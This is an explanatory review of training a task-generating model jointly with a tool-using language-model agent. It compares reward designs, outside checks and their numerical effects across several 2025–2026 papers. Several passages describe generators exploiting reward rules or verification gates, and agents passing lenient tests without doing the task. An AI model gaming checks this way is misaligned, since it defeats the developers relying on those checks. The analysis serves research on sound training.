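# Training a task generator jointly with a tool-using language-model agent

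## How a task generator and an agent are trained together

A tool-using agent is a language model that completes tasks by calling software, such as to query a database, book a flight or run code. Developers often train these agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the scores of its attempts determine how its weights (the adjustable numbers inside the model) change. People or a stronger model usually write the tasks beforehand. Some newer methods train a second model alongside the agent. This second model writes the agent's tasks or simulates the agent's environment, and it changes as the agent improves. Most published experiments are small, with models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

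### A task and its score

Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-R0*, print a task that their generator wrote late in training. A user wants a round trip from New York to Paris in the first week of July 2023, for two passengers in business class, and a hotel in central Paris for one night. The agent receives this request with a menu of two tools, one for booking flights and one for booking hotels. Each tool comes with a list of the arguments it needs. A correct answer consists of two tool calls, which are structured requests that a program can read and execute:

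```
FlightBooking(departureCity="New York", arrivalCity="Paris",
              departureDate="2023-07-01", arrivalDate="2023-07-02",
              passengerCount=2, cabinClass="business")
HotelBooking(city="Paris", checkInDate="2023-07-02",
             checkOutDate="2023-07-03", guestCount=2,
             locationPreference="central")
```

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the first word of reasoning to the last tool call. The training program compares the rollout with a reference answer and gives it a numerical reward, which in the simplest case is 1 if the rollout is correct and 0 otherwise. The success rate, p, is the share of the agent's rollouts on a task that are correct. Training samples only a handful of rollouts per task, so it uses an estimate of p, written p-hat.

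The generator produced the reference answer for the Paris task and wrongly put the dates in June. Acikgoz and colleagues give partial credit, with 20% of the score for the right tool, 30% for the right argument names and 50% for the right values. The July calls above would therefore score about 0.82 out of 1, while an agent that gave the June dates would get full marks. Other methods take the reference answer from a program, a document, or a vote among the agent's own answers, and much of the disagreement over these methods is about which source to use.

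Tasks that run over many turns need more than a list of tool calls. *SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains customer-service agents on tasks with three parts: an environment with tools, a written company policy and a database; a script for a simulated customer; and a checker that inspects the final state of the database and what the agent told the customer. If any part contradicts the others, the task can't be solved or its reward is wrong.

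### Why a fixed set of tasks runs out

Most of these methods train the agent with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to the DeepSeekMath paper. GRPO samples a group of rollouts on the same task. It computes each rollout's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the rollout's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

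Suppose the agent attempts the Paris task eight times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success then has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) reduce this calculation to counts in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*. The advantage is √(failures / successes) for a success and −√(successes / failures) for a failure. Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which gives +1.62 and −0.54 here and makes no substantive difference.

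| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure | Sum of absolute advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 5.29 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 6.93 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 8.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 5.29 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

The top and bottom rows show why new tasks are needed. When all eight rollouts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) derives the same result for tool-calling agents. In the middle rows, a lone success has the largest single advantage, whether the agent reasoned its way to the answer or guessed it, but the group as a whole has the largest effect on the weights when half of the rollouts succeed.

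A group of eight rollouts is uninformative when all eight succeed or all eight fail, which happens with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸ for a task with success rate p. This probability is under 1% at p = 0.5 but 66% at p = 0.95, and the computer time spent on uninformative groups is wasted. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, found that before any training, a model of 1.7 billion parameters failed all eight attempts or succeeded in all eight on 51.4% of a pool of 37,970 mathematics problems.

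The effect of the agent's improvement varies more than the argument implies. When Wang, Lu and colleagues trained a banking agent on a fixed pool of tasks, the share of groups in which every attempt succeeded rose modestly, from 18.0% in the first half of training to 22.3% in the second. In their airline domain, the share of uninformative groups stayed near 57% throughout, so the pool suited the agent poorly from the start and never got much worse.

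Selecting among existing tasks takes less work than writing new ones. A developer can filter the pool by difficulty, discard uninformative groups and sample replacements, or, as Koyluoglu does, predict which tasks will give mixed results before running rollouts on them. These methods stop helping once the agent solves nearly every task in the pool or the remaining tasks are far too hard for it.

### One round of the loop

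A task generator is a model that supplies new tasks during training. Papers also call it the proposer, the challenger or the environment policy, and they often call the agent the solver or the executor. In a co-evolution loop, training updates both the generator and the agent, each in response to the other.

In one round, the generator might write four tasks, each with a request, a menu of tools and a way to judge the answer. The agent attempts each task eight times and succeeds eight, four, two and zero times, respectively. The training program scores all 32 rollouts, and GRPO then updates the agent. Only the tasks with four and two successes contribute to that update.

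The agent's success rates on the four tasks, 100%, 50%, 25% and 0%, also determine the generator's reward. Under a common rule, the generator gets the highest reward for the 50% task and little or nothing for the 100% and 0% tasks, so the update makes it more likely to write tasks like the one the agent solved half the time. By the next round, the agent has improved a little and may solve such tasks 70% of the time, so the generator gets a higher reward for writing harder ones.

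The generator and the agent can be updated with different algorithms. Acikgoz and colleagues use GRPO for both, but Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, fine-tune the generator on its own past tasks, giving more weight to those that received a high reward. They also keep two growing datasets, one of the agent's well-formed rollouts and one of the generator's weighted tasks. The agent keeps sampling from older rollouts, which is meant to stop it from losing skills it learned early.

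The order of the updates varies too. Guo and colleagues update both models in every epoch, from the same batch of rollouts. Acikgoz and colleagues alternate, first freezing the agent and training the generator for 50 steps. During this phase, they estimate each task's difficulty from eight attempts by the frozen agent. Then they freeze the generator, have it write 10,000 candidate tasks, filter these to 2,000, and train the agent on them for 50 steps. Their main experiments repeat this cycle three times.

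When the generator and the agent are trained in alternation, each model learns while the other is fixed, and a gate can filter the generated tasks before they enter the training data. However, the tasks lag behind the agent, because the generator targets the agent as it was at the end of the previous cycle. The attempts used to estimate difficulty also do not train the agent. Simultaneous updates use each rollout both to estimate difficulty and to train the agent, and the tasks follow the agent's progress more closely, but each model then learns while the other is changing.

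The task generator and the agent can share one network, with one prompt for writing tasks and another for solving them, or each can have its own. Sharing saves memory, but it removed most of the benefit of training in the one direct comparison that Acikgoz and colleagues report. A model of 1.5 billion parameters rose from an average of 24.85 on five tool-calling benchmarks to 47.84 with separate weights, but only to 30.42 with shared weights. They attribute the difference to the two rewards pushing the shared weights in conflicting directions. That seems plausible, but the comparison covers only one small model, and a larger one might be able to learn both roles.

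### Two things called a simulator

The word "simulator" has two meanings in this literature. Guo and colleagues use "environment simulator" for their generator, which writes whole tasks. A world simulator instead predicts the results of the agent's actions. For example, it returns a list of flights if the agent searches for flights to Paris, and an error if the agent tries to book one that has sold out.

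The Paris task needs no world simulator, because the training program only compares the two calls with the reference answer and never runs them. A customer-service task does need one, because the agent must see the customer's reply and the contents of the database before choosing its next step. These responses can come from ordinary software, from a fixed language model, or from a model that trains along with the agent. Wang, Lu and colleagues combine the first two, running the tools on an actual database and using a large model, Kimi-K3, to play the customer.

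The survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines co-evolution as a process in which at least two components change over time and the changes in each put pressure on the other. Exchanging information alone does not count. The survey sorts the literature into three stages. In agent–agent co-evolution, several agents adapt to each other in a fixed environment, as when one model learns to attack and another to defend. In agent–environment co-evolution, the environment changes as well. In meta co-evolution, which has few examples so far, the system can also revise the rules by which it changes.

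Joint training of a task generator and an agent is a form of agent–environment co-evolution. Zong and colleagues treat a model that writes tasks as part of the environment rather than a peer of the agent, because it neither competes nor cooperates with the agent inside the task. They divide the environment into the tasks the agent faces, the feedback on its work, and the space in which it acts. Task generators change the tasks, and trained world simulators change the space.

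Their definition requires the tasks to change in response to the agent, but it doesn't require training the model that writes them. A generator with frozen weights can therefore meet the definition if it reads the agent's latest failures and writes new tasks accordingly. In the stricter sense, a co-evolution loop updates both models, and researchers still disagree about whether updating the generator helps enough to justify the extra training.

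### Where the idea came from

The idea is much older than language models. Hillis (1990), in *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, used simulated evolution to search for the shortest sorting network for 16 numbers. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of compare-and-swap steps that puts a list of numbers in order. At first he scored each network on a random sample of test lists. After a few generations, nearly all the viable networks passed most of the tests, so he could no longer use the scores to tell good networks from better ones. GRPO has the same problem with a fixed pool of tasks.

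Hillis then let the tests evolve too. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 test lists, and its score was the number of lists that the network at the same spot on a grid failed to sort. The best network from the original procedure needed 65 exchanges. The best network evolved with parasites needed 61, one more than the best network then known.

Hillis could reward a test just for defeating the network, because every list of numbers can be sorted and so no test was impossible. Few other domains have that guarantee, and much of the later work is about finding a substitute. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (2017), one agent, Alice, sets tasks for another, Bob, and steers him towards states he has trouble reaching.

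Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, generated obstacle courses while training simulated two-legged walkers to cross them. An earlier method, minimal criterion coevolution, kept a maze only if a current solver could solve it. POET also kept courses that no walker could cross yet, if they looked learnable with further training. It produced walkers that could cross courses on which direct training from scratch had failed. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) named this line of research unsupervised environment design and introduced PAIRED, which rewards the environment builder for the gap between two agents' results. This reward favours environments that are hard but feasible.

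A language model that writes tasks in plain English can go wrong in more ways than a program that places stumps on a track. It can write a task that is impossible, or one whose details conflict, such as a July request with June dates. Researchers have addressed this problem in four ways. Some reward the generator for tasks that the agent solves about half the time, reasoning that these produce the most contrast within a group of attempts. Others admit a task only if it passes a check outside both models, such as a program that executes the reference answer. Still others train the world simulator as well, so that its responses to the agent's actions improve or grow harder along with the agent. And some leave the task generator untrained and have a capable fixed model write new tasks from a record of what the agent can and cannot yet do.

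## The case for rewarding tasks the agent solves about half the time

A generator rewarded for defeating the agent, as Hillis's tests were for defeating sorting networks, could write requests that contradict themselves. Researchers who favour a half-success target therefore want the generator to look for tasks at the edge of the agent's ability instead. Guo and colleagues call this edge the "zone of proximal development", the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for tasks a learner can do with help but not yet alone. They place it at a success rate of 50%, where a pass-or-fail score varies most from one attempt to the next.

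Rewarding tasks the agent solves about half the time requires a way to tell success from failure. Guo and colleagues, like Acikgoz and colleagues, compare the agent's answer with a reference answer that comes with the generated task. *Agent0* (Xia, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses no reference answer and instead measures how often the agent gives the same answer across repeated attempts.

### A bell curve and a narrow filter

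Guo and colleagues start from 544 training samples and have the generator write variations on them. The generator and the agent both begin as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. For a structured action such as a tool call, the agent gets a reward of 1 if the action matches the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. A free-text answer gets a similarity score between 0 and 1.

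Here p-hat is the share of successes in a whole batch of variations, and the generator's reward is

```
R = exp(−β × (p-hat − 0.5)²)
```

The reward is 1 when half of the batch succeeds. It falls in a bell curve as the success rate moves above or below half, and β controls how steeply.

Guo and colleagues use this reward to update the generator by reward-weighted regression, which trains the generator on its own tasks, each weighted in proportion to exp(λR), with λ set to 1. A penalty for moving away from the original model and a cap on the size of each step slow the changes. Unlike GRPO, which would make tasks with below-average rewards less likely, reward-weighted regression gives every task a positive weight, so the generator still imitates tasks with poor rewards, only less strongly.

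Before this update, Guo and colleagues drop every batch whose success rate is more than 0.1 from the target from the generator's training data, so that the generator does not overfit to brief spikes. The agent still trains on the dropped batches. The generator learns only from batches with success rates between 40% and 60%, where the bell curve may be almost flat. The published settings omit β, but its effect is easy to calculate for a range of values.

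| β | Reward at 0% or 100% success | Reward at 40% or 60% success | Weight of a 50% batch relative to a 40% batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 50 | under 0.01 | 0.61 | 1.48 |
| 100 | under 0.01 | 0.37 | 1.88 |

The ratio in the last column stays below e, about 2.72, for any β, because R lies between 0 and 1. At β = 10, a batch that the agent always solves already gets very little reward, but the best batch in the update counts only 10% more than the worst. Unless β is very large, the update is close to plain fine-tuning on whatever passed the filter.

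With small batches, β may not matter. In the appendix, Guo and colleagues describe an untrained version of the generator that writes four variations per prompt. If the trained version also writes four and the agent tries each once, the success rate can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Only batches with exactly two successes pass the filter, and they all get the same weight.

The code may work differently. A copy of the README from Guo and colleagues' repository describes the 0.1 setting as a filter on the top and bottom 10% of prompts, which would keep most batches. At β = 10, a batch with a 50% success rate would then count 2.5 times as much as one in which the agent always fails. The bell curve would matter more under this rule, but part of each update would also train the generator to imitate tasks the agent always fails.

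Another weakness is that p-hat pools several tasks. If the agent always solves two variations in a batch and never solves the other two, the batch has a 50% success rate and earns the full reward. But with GRPO, the agent learns nothing from any of the four tasks.

Guo and colleagues also prove that the reward ranks tasks correctly if the agent attempts them often enough. For two kinds of task whose true success rates lie at distances Δ₁ < Δ₂ from the target, the chance that the reward fails to favour the closer one is at most 4 × exp(−(2/9)(Δ₂ − Δ₁)²n), where n is the number of attempts at each. This bound is weak for small n. Even when one task is exactly on target and the agent never solves the other, eight attempts give a bound of 2.6, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Bringing the bound below 5% takes 79 attempts. The true risk in this extreme case is much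 lower, under 1% with eight attempts. But noise is a real problem when the tasks' success rates are more similar. With eight attempts at each, the reward fails to rank a 50% task above a 35% task 54% of the time, counting ties as failures.

The filter also makes it hard for the generator to start learning, because the agent's initial success rate on the generated tasks is only 13.8%. If every task had that same success rate, a batch of four would contain exactly two successes 8.5% of the time, and a batch of eight would contain exactly four 1.4% of the time. The generator would train on a small fraction of its output, and since those batches would pass the filter by chance, imitating them would teach it nothing about difficulty. The generator can learn something useful early on only if its tasks already vary in difficulty, so that batches near 50% are in fact easier than the rest. The tasks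 probably do vary, since they come from 544 different samples.

The agent has an easier start, because at a success rate of 13.8%, a group of eight attempts contains at least one success about 70% of the time. GRPO can therefore improve the agent while the generator barely changes. In the experiment, the success rate climbed from 13.8% to between roughly 40% and 60% and stayed there for most of training. Guo and colleagues credit the generator with this, but the agent's own learning could explain the climb. The levelling off is better evidence for their view, because an agent that kept improving on tasks of fixed difficulty should have gone past 60%. They also take the growth in average response length, from 137 to 204 tokens (pieces of words) by the sixth epoch, as a sign of harder tasks. This is weaker evidence, since reinforcement learning can lengthen a model's answers even when the tasks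 stay the same.

The trained agent averaged 53.6 on five benchmarks, compared with 33.0 for the same model before training.

### Agreement in place of success

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the forerunner of these systems, separately trained two copies of one base model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them. Neither used tools. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward*, restate the Challenger's reward as 1 − 2|m − 0.5|, where m is the share of the Solver's answers that match its most common answer. The reward is 1 when half of the answers match and falls linearly to 0 when all of them do. A developer therefore needs neither a dataset nor an answer key. Huang and colleagues report that after three rounds, Qwen3-8B-Base's average score on general-domain tests had risen by 3.81 points.

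Xia and colleagues keep this reward and give both models a Python interpreter. They prompt the generator to write a new competition mathematics problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. The agent answers each problem ten times, writing and running code as it works. The uncertainty reward is 1 − 2|p-hat − 0.5|, where p-hat is the share of the ten answers that match the most common one.

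Two more terms go into the generator's reward. One is a bonus for tool use, γ × min(number of calls, 4), where γ is a scaling constant. The other is a penalty for repetition. The program groups problems that share a lot of wording, using a measure of overlap called BLEU, and penalizes each problem in proportion to the size of its group. The full reward is

```
format × max(0, λ_unc × uncertainty + λ_tool × tool bonus − repetition)
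```

where "format" is a check that the output has the required layout.

Xia and colleagues set λ_tool to 0.6 but give no values for γ or λ_unc, so the balance between uncertainty and tool use is unclear. If both were 1, four tool calls would earn 2.4 whether or not they helped, while perfect uncertainty would earn only 1. The generator could then gain more by prompting the agent to run code than by setting tasks the agent solves about half the time.

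A reward for half-agreement can't account for the agent's gain without these extra terms. With the full method, the 8-billion-parameter agent averaged 58.2 on seven mathematics benchmarks. It averaged 48.7 without the tool bonus and 47.9 without the repetition penalty. The untrained model scored 53.2 when Xia and colleagues gave it the interpreter, so with either term removed, training made the agent worse at mathematics.

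In each round, Xia and colleagues train the generator for up to 5 steps, then freeze it while it writes a large pool of problems. They keep the problems whose p-hat is within 0.25 of one half. With ten answers, three to seven must agree, although the paper also gives the range as 0.3 to 0.8, which would admit eight. The agent then trains on these problems for up to 40 steps. A rollout gets a reward of 1 if it matches the agent's own most common answer, which serves as the reference answer. The generator's prompt also asks for a final answer to each problem, but neither reward uses it.

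Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 84. Five of the ten rollouts make the same mistake and answer 96, three answer 84, and the other two give other numbers. Because p-hat is 0.5, the problem earns the highest possible uncertainty reward and passes the filter, with 96 as its label. If the answers split the same way during training, GRPO gives every rollout that answers 96 an advantage of +1 and every other rollout, including the correct ones, an advantage of −1. This makes the agent more likely to repeat the mistake and the generator more likely to write problems that cause it.

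Flawed problems can receive high rewards in the same way. Xia and colleagues include one from the third round as an example of how the problems grow more complex. In it, a circle is divided into 2,023 equal arcs, some of the endpoints are coloured, and the solver must find a probability given that two diametrically opposite points are both red. Since 2,023 is odd, no two endpoints are opposite each other, and the problem doesn't specify how the remaining points are coloured. The agent's answers to such a problem are likely to vary widely, but if four or five out of ten happen to match, the problem receives an uncertainty reward of at least 0.8.

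This possibility complicates the evidence that the problems got harder. The agent from the first round passed 64.0% of the first round's problems, 58.5% of the second's and 51.0% of the third's. Either harder problems or a growing share of flawed ones would produce this decline. The tool bonus rewards tool calls, and their average number per problem rose from 1.65 to 2.60 over the same rounds.

Majority-vote labels are unreliable when agreement is low, so Xia and colleagues modify GRPO to give doubtful labels less influence. Their version, Ambiguity-Dynamic Policy Optimization (ADPO), multiplies each advantage by a factor that grows with p-hat. When the majority answer is wrong, this shrinks the update towards it but does not reverse it.

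ADPO also changes clipping, the limit on how far a single update can raise the probability of a token. It loosens the limit when agreement is low, on the reasoning that the right answer to an ambiguous problem may be one the agent rarely gives. However, the upper limit affects only rollouts with a positive advantage, and under majority voting those are the ones that match the most common answer. When the majority is wrong, the looser limit lets updates reinforce the wrong answer more, while the rare correct answer still has a negative advantage. Replacing ADPO with standard GRPO lowered the mathematics average by 2.0 points, far less than removing either of the extra terms in the generator's reward did.

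Yang and colleagues object that uncertainty measures only how confused the agent is, not whether a tool would help. Their generator writes questions and answers about images. The generator's main reward is the agent's success rate with tools minus its success rate without them. After three rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way reached an overall accuracy of 43.7%, compared with 42.2% under the R-Zero reward. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the figures were 52.0% and 51.4%.

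These advantages are small, and unlike the half-success target, the new reward is highest for questions that the agent always answers correctly with tools and never without them. The agent learns nothing from such questions under GRPO. Yang and colleagues note that learning stalls at this point, and they discard questions with a success rate of 0% or 100% before training the agent.

### A plateau, and checks on the task itself

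Acikgoz and colleagues use a generator that writes a reference answer together with the request and the menu of tools. They begin each task with a randomly drawn specification, which sets the domain (one of 32, such as finance or travel), the form of the conversation, the number of tools and the number of calls in the reference answer. They found that generators produced repetitive tasks without such constraints.

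Their generator's reward has several parts:

- **Format:** one point each for including all the required sections, for a tool menu that a program can read, and for a readable reference answer.
- **Validity:** 0.4 if the tool in the reference answer is on the menu, 0.4 if the call has all the required arguments, and 0.2 if the argument values appear in the request.
- **Difficulty:** up to 1 point, depending on how many of eight attempts by the frozen agent match the reference answer.
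- **Coherence:** up to 1 point, from the agent's own rating of how well the request and the reference answer fit together.

GRPO compares generated tasks with one another, so points that every task earns cancel out. Once the generator has learned to write well-formed tasks, most of its updates come from differences in difficulty and coherence.

The difficulty reward is 1 for any success rate from 25% to 75%. Outside that range, it falls along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.12, and it is 0 if no attempt succeeds, because such a task is probably broken. The next table compares this reward with the other two, scaled to eight attempts. Xia and colleagues count an answer as a success if it matches the most common answer, so their count can't be zero.

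| Successes out of 8 | Guo and colleagues, if β = 10 | Xia and colleagues, uncertainty only | Acikgoz and colleagues, difficulty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.11 |

Acikgoz and colleagues chose a plateau because eight attempts give only a rough estimate of difficulty. A task with a true success rate of 50% earns 0.97 on average under their reward. Under a straight-line reward that peaks at 50%, the same task would earn only 0.73, because the estimate often misses the peak by chance. However, the plateau distinguishes less sharply between tasks. A task with a true success rate of 25% still earns 0.79, compared with 0.48 under the straight-line reward.

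The sloping sides of the difficulty reward seem to matter. When Acikgoz and colleagues replaced them with a sudden drop to zero, the average benchmark score of their 1.5-billion-parameter agent fell by 3.7 points, almost as much as the 4.3 points it lost when they removed the difficulty reward entirely. They have not published a full analysis of variation between runs, so the 0.6-point difference may be noise.

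Neither the validity checks nor the difficulty reward guarantees a correct reference answer. In the Paris task, the tool names and required arguments were valid, so the generator could lose at most the 0.2 points for argument values because of the wrong June dates. The difficulty reward would reveal the error only if none of the eight attempts gave those dates. If two attempts repeated the mistake, the task would receive the full difficulty reward. The coherence rating might reveal the error, but it comes from the same small agent that is still learning the task. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that small models sometimes write tasks that pass every check but teach the agent little, though they describe such cases as rare.

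Between the two training phases, Acikgoz and colleagues filter the candidate tasks. They remove near-duplicates, run the agent several times on each remaining task, and keep those on which it consistently gives the reference answer. They then sort these tasks into easy, medium and hard, select a balanced mix, and train the agent on them in roughly that order. The consistency check removes many wrong reference answers, but it works against the difficulty reward because the agent is most consistent on tasks it already finds easy.

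Three rounds of this training raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score by 23 points, to 47.84. A 3-billion-parameter model from the same family started higher and gained 4.5 points.

The smaller model lost 17.4 of those points when the two roles shared one network, four times as many as it lost without the difficulty reward. Acikgoz and colleagues contrast tool use with games such as Go, where one network can play both sides because they have the same goal. In tool use, the generator must explore a wide range of possible tasks, while the agent must make exact calls. Huang and colleagues, Guo and colleagues, and Xia and colleagues also train two separate models.

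### What each reward leaves unpunished

In all of these systems, the reference answer comes from the generator or the agent. If both models make the same mistake, a task with a wrong reference answer can therefore appear to have the right difficulty. The table covers only the generator's reward, and some systems filter out some of the flawed tasks this reward misses before the agent trains on them.

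| Reward | What it encourages | What it leaves unpunished |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Questions on which half of the agent's answers agree | Agreement on a wrong answer; ambiguous questions |
| Guo and colleagues | Batches in which about half of the attempts match the reference answers | Wrong reference answers that the agent sometimes repeats; batches that mix trivial and impossible tasks; repetition |
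| Xia and colleagues | Problems that split the agent's answers, lead it to run code and differ in wording from the rest of the batch | Agreement on a wrong answer; tool calls that do not help; the same problem in different words |
| Acikgoz and colleagues | Well-formed tasks on which two to six of eight attempts match the reference answer | Wrong reference answers that the agent sometimes repeats; unrealistic requests; repetition |
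| Yang and colleagues | Questions that the agent answers correctly with tools and wrongly without them | Questions that the agent always answers correctly with tools, from which GRPO learns nothing |

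## The case for admitting only tasks that an outside check accepts

A reward for difficulty can miss broken tasks, so some researchers instead check each generated task and admit only those that pass to the training data. The check relies on something neither model controls, such as a Python interpreter or a collection of documents. In the strong form of this view, the check keeps the training loop sound whatever reward the generator receives, because broken tasks never reach the agent.

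The protection a gate gives depends on what the outside source can verify. An interpreter can verify what a program returns. A document supplies a fact, but the generator still has to turn it into a sensible question. When the generator writes a test, outside software runs it, but the test may check for the wrong thing.

### A program that computes the answer

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) use a Python interpreter to decide which tasks to admit. One model is both the generator and the agent, and its only starting material is a trivial program that returns its input. As the generator, the model writes a short program and an input for it, and the interpreter runs the program to get the output. As the agent, the model has to predict the output, find an input that gives a stated output, or write a program that fits a set of examples, all without running any code.

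A generated program passes the check if it runs without error and returns something, uses no software packages from a list of risky ones, and gives the same output when run twice. The training program stores every task that passes and takes tasks from this store whenever a new batch contains too few valid ones.

For output prediction, this prevents wrong reference answers, because the right answer is defined as whatever the program returns. The agent therefore gets no reward for a wrong answer, even if the task generator makes the same mistake.

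The check can still accept flawed tasks. A program that returns 0 or 1 at random gives the same output twice half of the time, so the check accepts half of such programs. In tasks that ask for a program, the generator also writes a short description of what the program should do, which can be wrong because Zhao and colleagues place no constraints on it.

The generator's reward depends on the agent's success rate:

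```
R = 0           if p-hat = 0 or p-hat = 1
R = 1 − p-hat   otherwise
```

With eight attempts, a task the agent solves once earns 0.875, and one it solves four times earns 0.5. The reward therefore favours harder tasks than a target band centred on 50% does. Tasks the agent never solves earn nothing, and proposals that fail the gate incur a penalty.

Zhao and colleagues report gains of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points on coding and mathematics benchmarks for coding models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 50.4, while the best comparable model trained on human-written problems scored 48.6. These scores show that a training loop that admits only tasks accepted by an outside check can work at this scale, but not how much of the gain came from the check and how much from the reward.

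*Propose, Solve, Verify* uses a stricter outside check called formal verification, in which software proves that a program meets a precise specification. Ordinary tests try a program on a few inputs and can miss errors. The proof rules out a wrong solution, but it can't show that the generator's specification describes a useful task.

### Answers drawn from documents

A code interpreter can't compute the answers to most questions that a search agent faces, so *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the answer, which is drawn from a preset list. The generator searches Wikipedia for facts about the answer, then writes a question that leads to it. Given a person's name, for example, the generator might look up that person's career and ask who held a certain series of posts.

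The gate first rejects any question that is very short, contains its own answer, or was written without the generator running a search. The agent then has to answer the remaining questions from the documents the generator found, without searching. Only questions it answers correctly go into training, where the agent has to find the evidence itself.

Lu and colleagues reward the generator with 1 minus the agent's success rate in these later attempts, even for questions that the agent never solves. Without a gate, the generator could therefore earn the maximum reward by writing nonsense. The gate admits only questions that the agent has already answered once with the evidence in front of it.

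The generator can still exploit the gate. If it has retrieved five biographies, it can ask which person was born earliest. The agent can answer from the five biographies, but on the open web the question has no definite answer. Lu and colleagues therefore mix in unrelated documents from other searches, which makes such questions harder to answer during the check. They tested several versions on a 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows the model's average scores over three general question-answering benchmarks and four that require combining several facts.

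| Training | General questions | Questions combining facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 36.5 |
| No document check | 49.5 | 36.7 |
| Check with no unrelated documents | 58.5 | 38.2 |
| Check with 4 unrelated documents | 60.0 | 41.6 |
| Check with 7 unrelated documents | 57.8 | 35.9 |

Training without the document check barely improved the agent, but didn't make it worse. Most of the improvement on general questions came from the check. On questions that combine facts, the check helps less, and it doesn't help at all when it includes seven unrelated documents, perhaps because the agent then gets too many valid questions wrong.

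This check is only partly external. The answers and documents come from elsewhere, but the model being trained determines whether a question is answerable. It can reject a good question that it can't yet interpret correctly, or accept a bad one because it has memorized the answer. *SearchMaster* (2026) objects instead that a preset list of answers limits which tasks the generator can explore.

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) drops the preset list and has the generator read a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents, then write a question and answer based on it. The agent, which is the same model in a different role, answers without seeing the passage. The generator therefore has information that the agent lacks and a steady supply of new material.

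However, Liu and colleagues count a question as valid if it has the right format and a program can parse it. They don't check whether the passage supports the answer. In one of their examples, the passage gives the sizes of the Sun and Moon and the distance from Earth to the Sun. Early in training, the generator writes a question about the Moon's diameter, which it can copy from the text. Later, it writes one about an alien planet with a moon of the same size in a slightly different orbit, where the solver must work out how far away the planet's star must be for perfect eclipses. The answer is correct, but only because the generator got the geometry right. As the questions grow harder, basing them on documents gives less assurance that the answers are correct.

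The documents do seem to help. A 4-billion-parameter model that scored 35.8 before training reached 43.9 with them and 40.7 without them. Liu and colleagues also kept the documents and compared four rewards for the generator. Scores ranged from 40.7 with the *Absolute Zero* reward to 44.9 with a reward that peaks when half of the answers are correct. The choice of reward mattered at least as much as access to documents, which is evidence against treating the reward as secondary. But all of these runs finished above the untrained model, so we can learn little from them about what prevents collapse.

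### A test written with each task

An agent that exchanges a customer's order has to leave a database in the right state, which differs from task to task. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025), the generator therefore writes a test for each task. It first tries out the available tools, then writes a request, a program that tests the result, an example solution, and three examples of failure. An outside check runs the code and admits the task only if the solution passes the test and all three failures fail it.

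With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the generator, 47.7% of tasks had a test that would run. That fell to 9.5% when the generator also had to supply a solution that passed the test, and to 5.2% when the failure examples were required too.

Zhou and colleagues inspected 50 attempts by the agent under each version of the gate. Requiring a working solution removed many impossible tasks, but it raised the share of attempts that passed without fulfilling the request. Some tests were so lenient that an agent could pass by doing nothing. Since any solution passes such a test, the solution check keeps nearly all of these tests while discarding most of the others. If 5% of the runnable tests accepted anything, they would make up about a quarter of the tasks left after the check. The failure examples in the full gate fixed this, and none of the 50 attempts under that gate passed without fulfilling the request.

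Many impossible tasks remained. One request was to return "one of my latest orders" without specifying which. The generator had picked a specific order, so its solution passed its own test, but the agent had no way to find out which order that was. The Paris task from *Tool-R0* could also pass if the generator wrote its mistaken June dates into both the test and the solution. Running the code shows only whether the solution passes the test, not whether either one matches the request.

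Impossible tasks did limited damage because Zhou and colleagues mainly fine-tuned the agent on its successful attempts. Such a task usually wasted computing time without teaching the agent anything false. A lenient test would have done more harm, because failed attempts would have passed it and become training examples.

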